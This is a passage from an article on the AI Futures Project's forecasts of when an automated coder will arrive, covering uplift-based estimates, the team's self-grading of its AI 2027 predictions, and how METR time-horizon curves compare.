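The AI Futures Project has since come to rely less on time horizons. Later in 2026, it added a forecast based on AI companies' revenue and another based on "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Growing that part from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The result depends heavily on today's value. If uplift is already 4, the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff, the same calculation gives 13 months. If it is 1.04, the lowest figure from a METR study that METR thinks was biased downwards, the calculation gives 44 months.

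Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods produced similar dates, which made him more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The forecasters concede that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simplified uplift model before settling on his inputs for it. Their overall forecasts became slightly earlier. A third forecaster on the team, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

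In the same update, they changed what they were forecasting. Their dates now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically possible, with no government intervention to slow it down. If governments do slow it down and the dates pass, the missed dates alone won't show that the forecasts were wrong.

### On schedule, but for which reason?

The AI Futures Project has also graded its own story against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantifiable measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The later update put the figure at roughly 70–90%. Part of the difference may be due to method, because the project had dropped some of the older predictions and begun to estimate AI's effect on research separately for public and internal systems. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the story's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

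The authors judge that they did well on the story's early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", and worse on the middle of the year. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a top priority. The authors haven't heard of this happening and think they would have if it had. They also expected the public to become much more concerned about AI than the survey they were tracking has shown.

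The story's early predictions can be accurate even if parts of the model are wrong. Suppose again that the time horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025 and the first doubling took 4.5 months.

| Time since March 2025 | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95 minutes | 115 minutes |
| 3 years | 64 hours | About 9,900 hours |

After three years, one curve gives about a week and a half of work and the other about five years. After one year, they differ by only 20 minutes, about the size of a correction METR made in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The 1.5-hour record from that spring is close to the constant curve, and the Mythos preview's result of just over 3 hours is above both. We can't yet tell from such results whether doublings are getting shorter, the assumption titotal criticised most. The results do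 support Lifland and Jurkovic's decision to give weight to METR's faster recent trend, because the long-run doubling time of seven months would have given a horizon of only about 49 minutes after a year.
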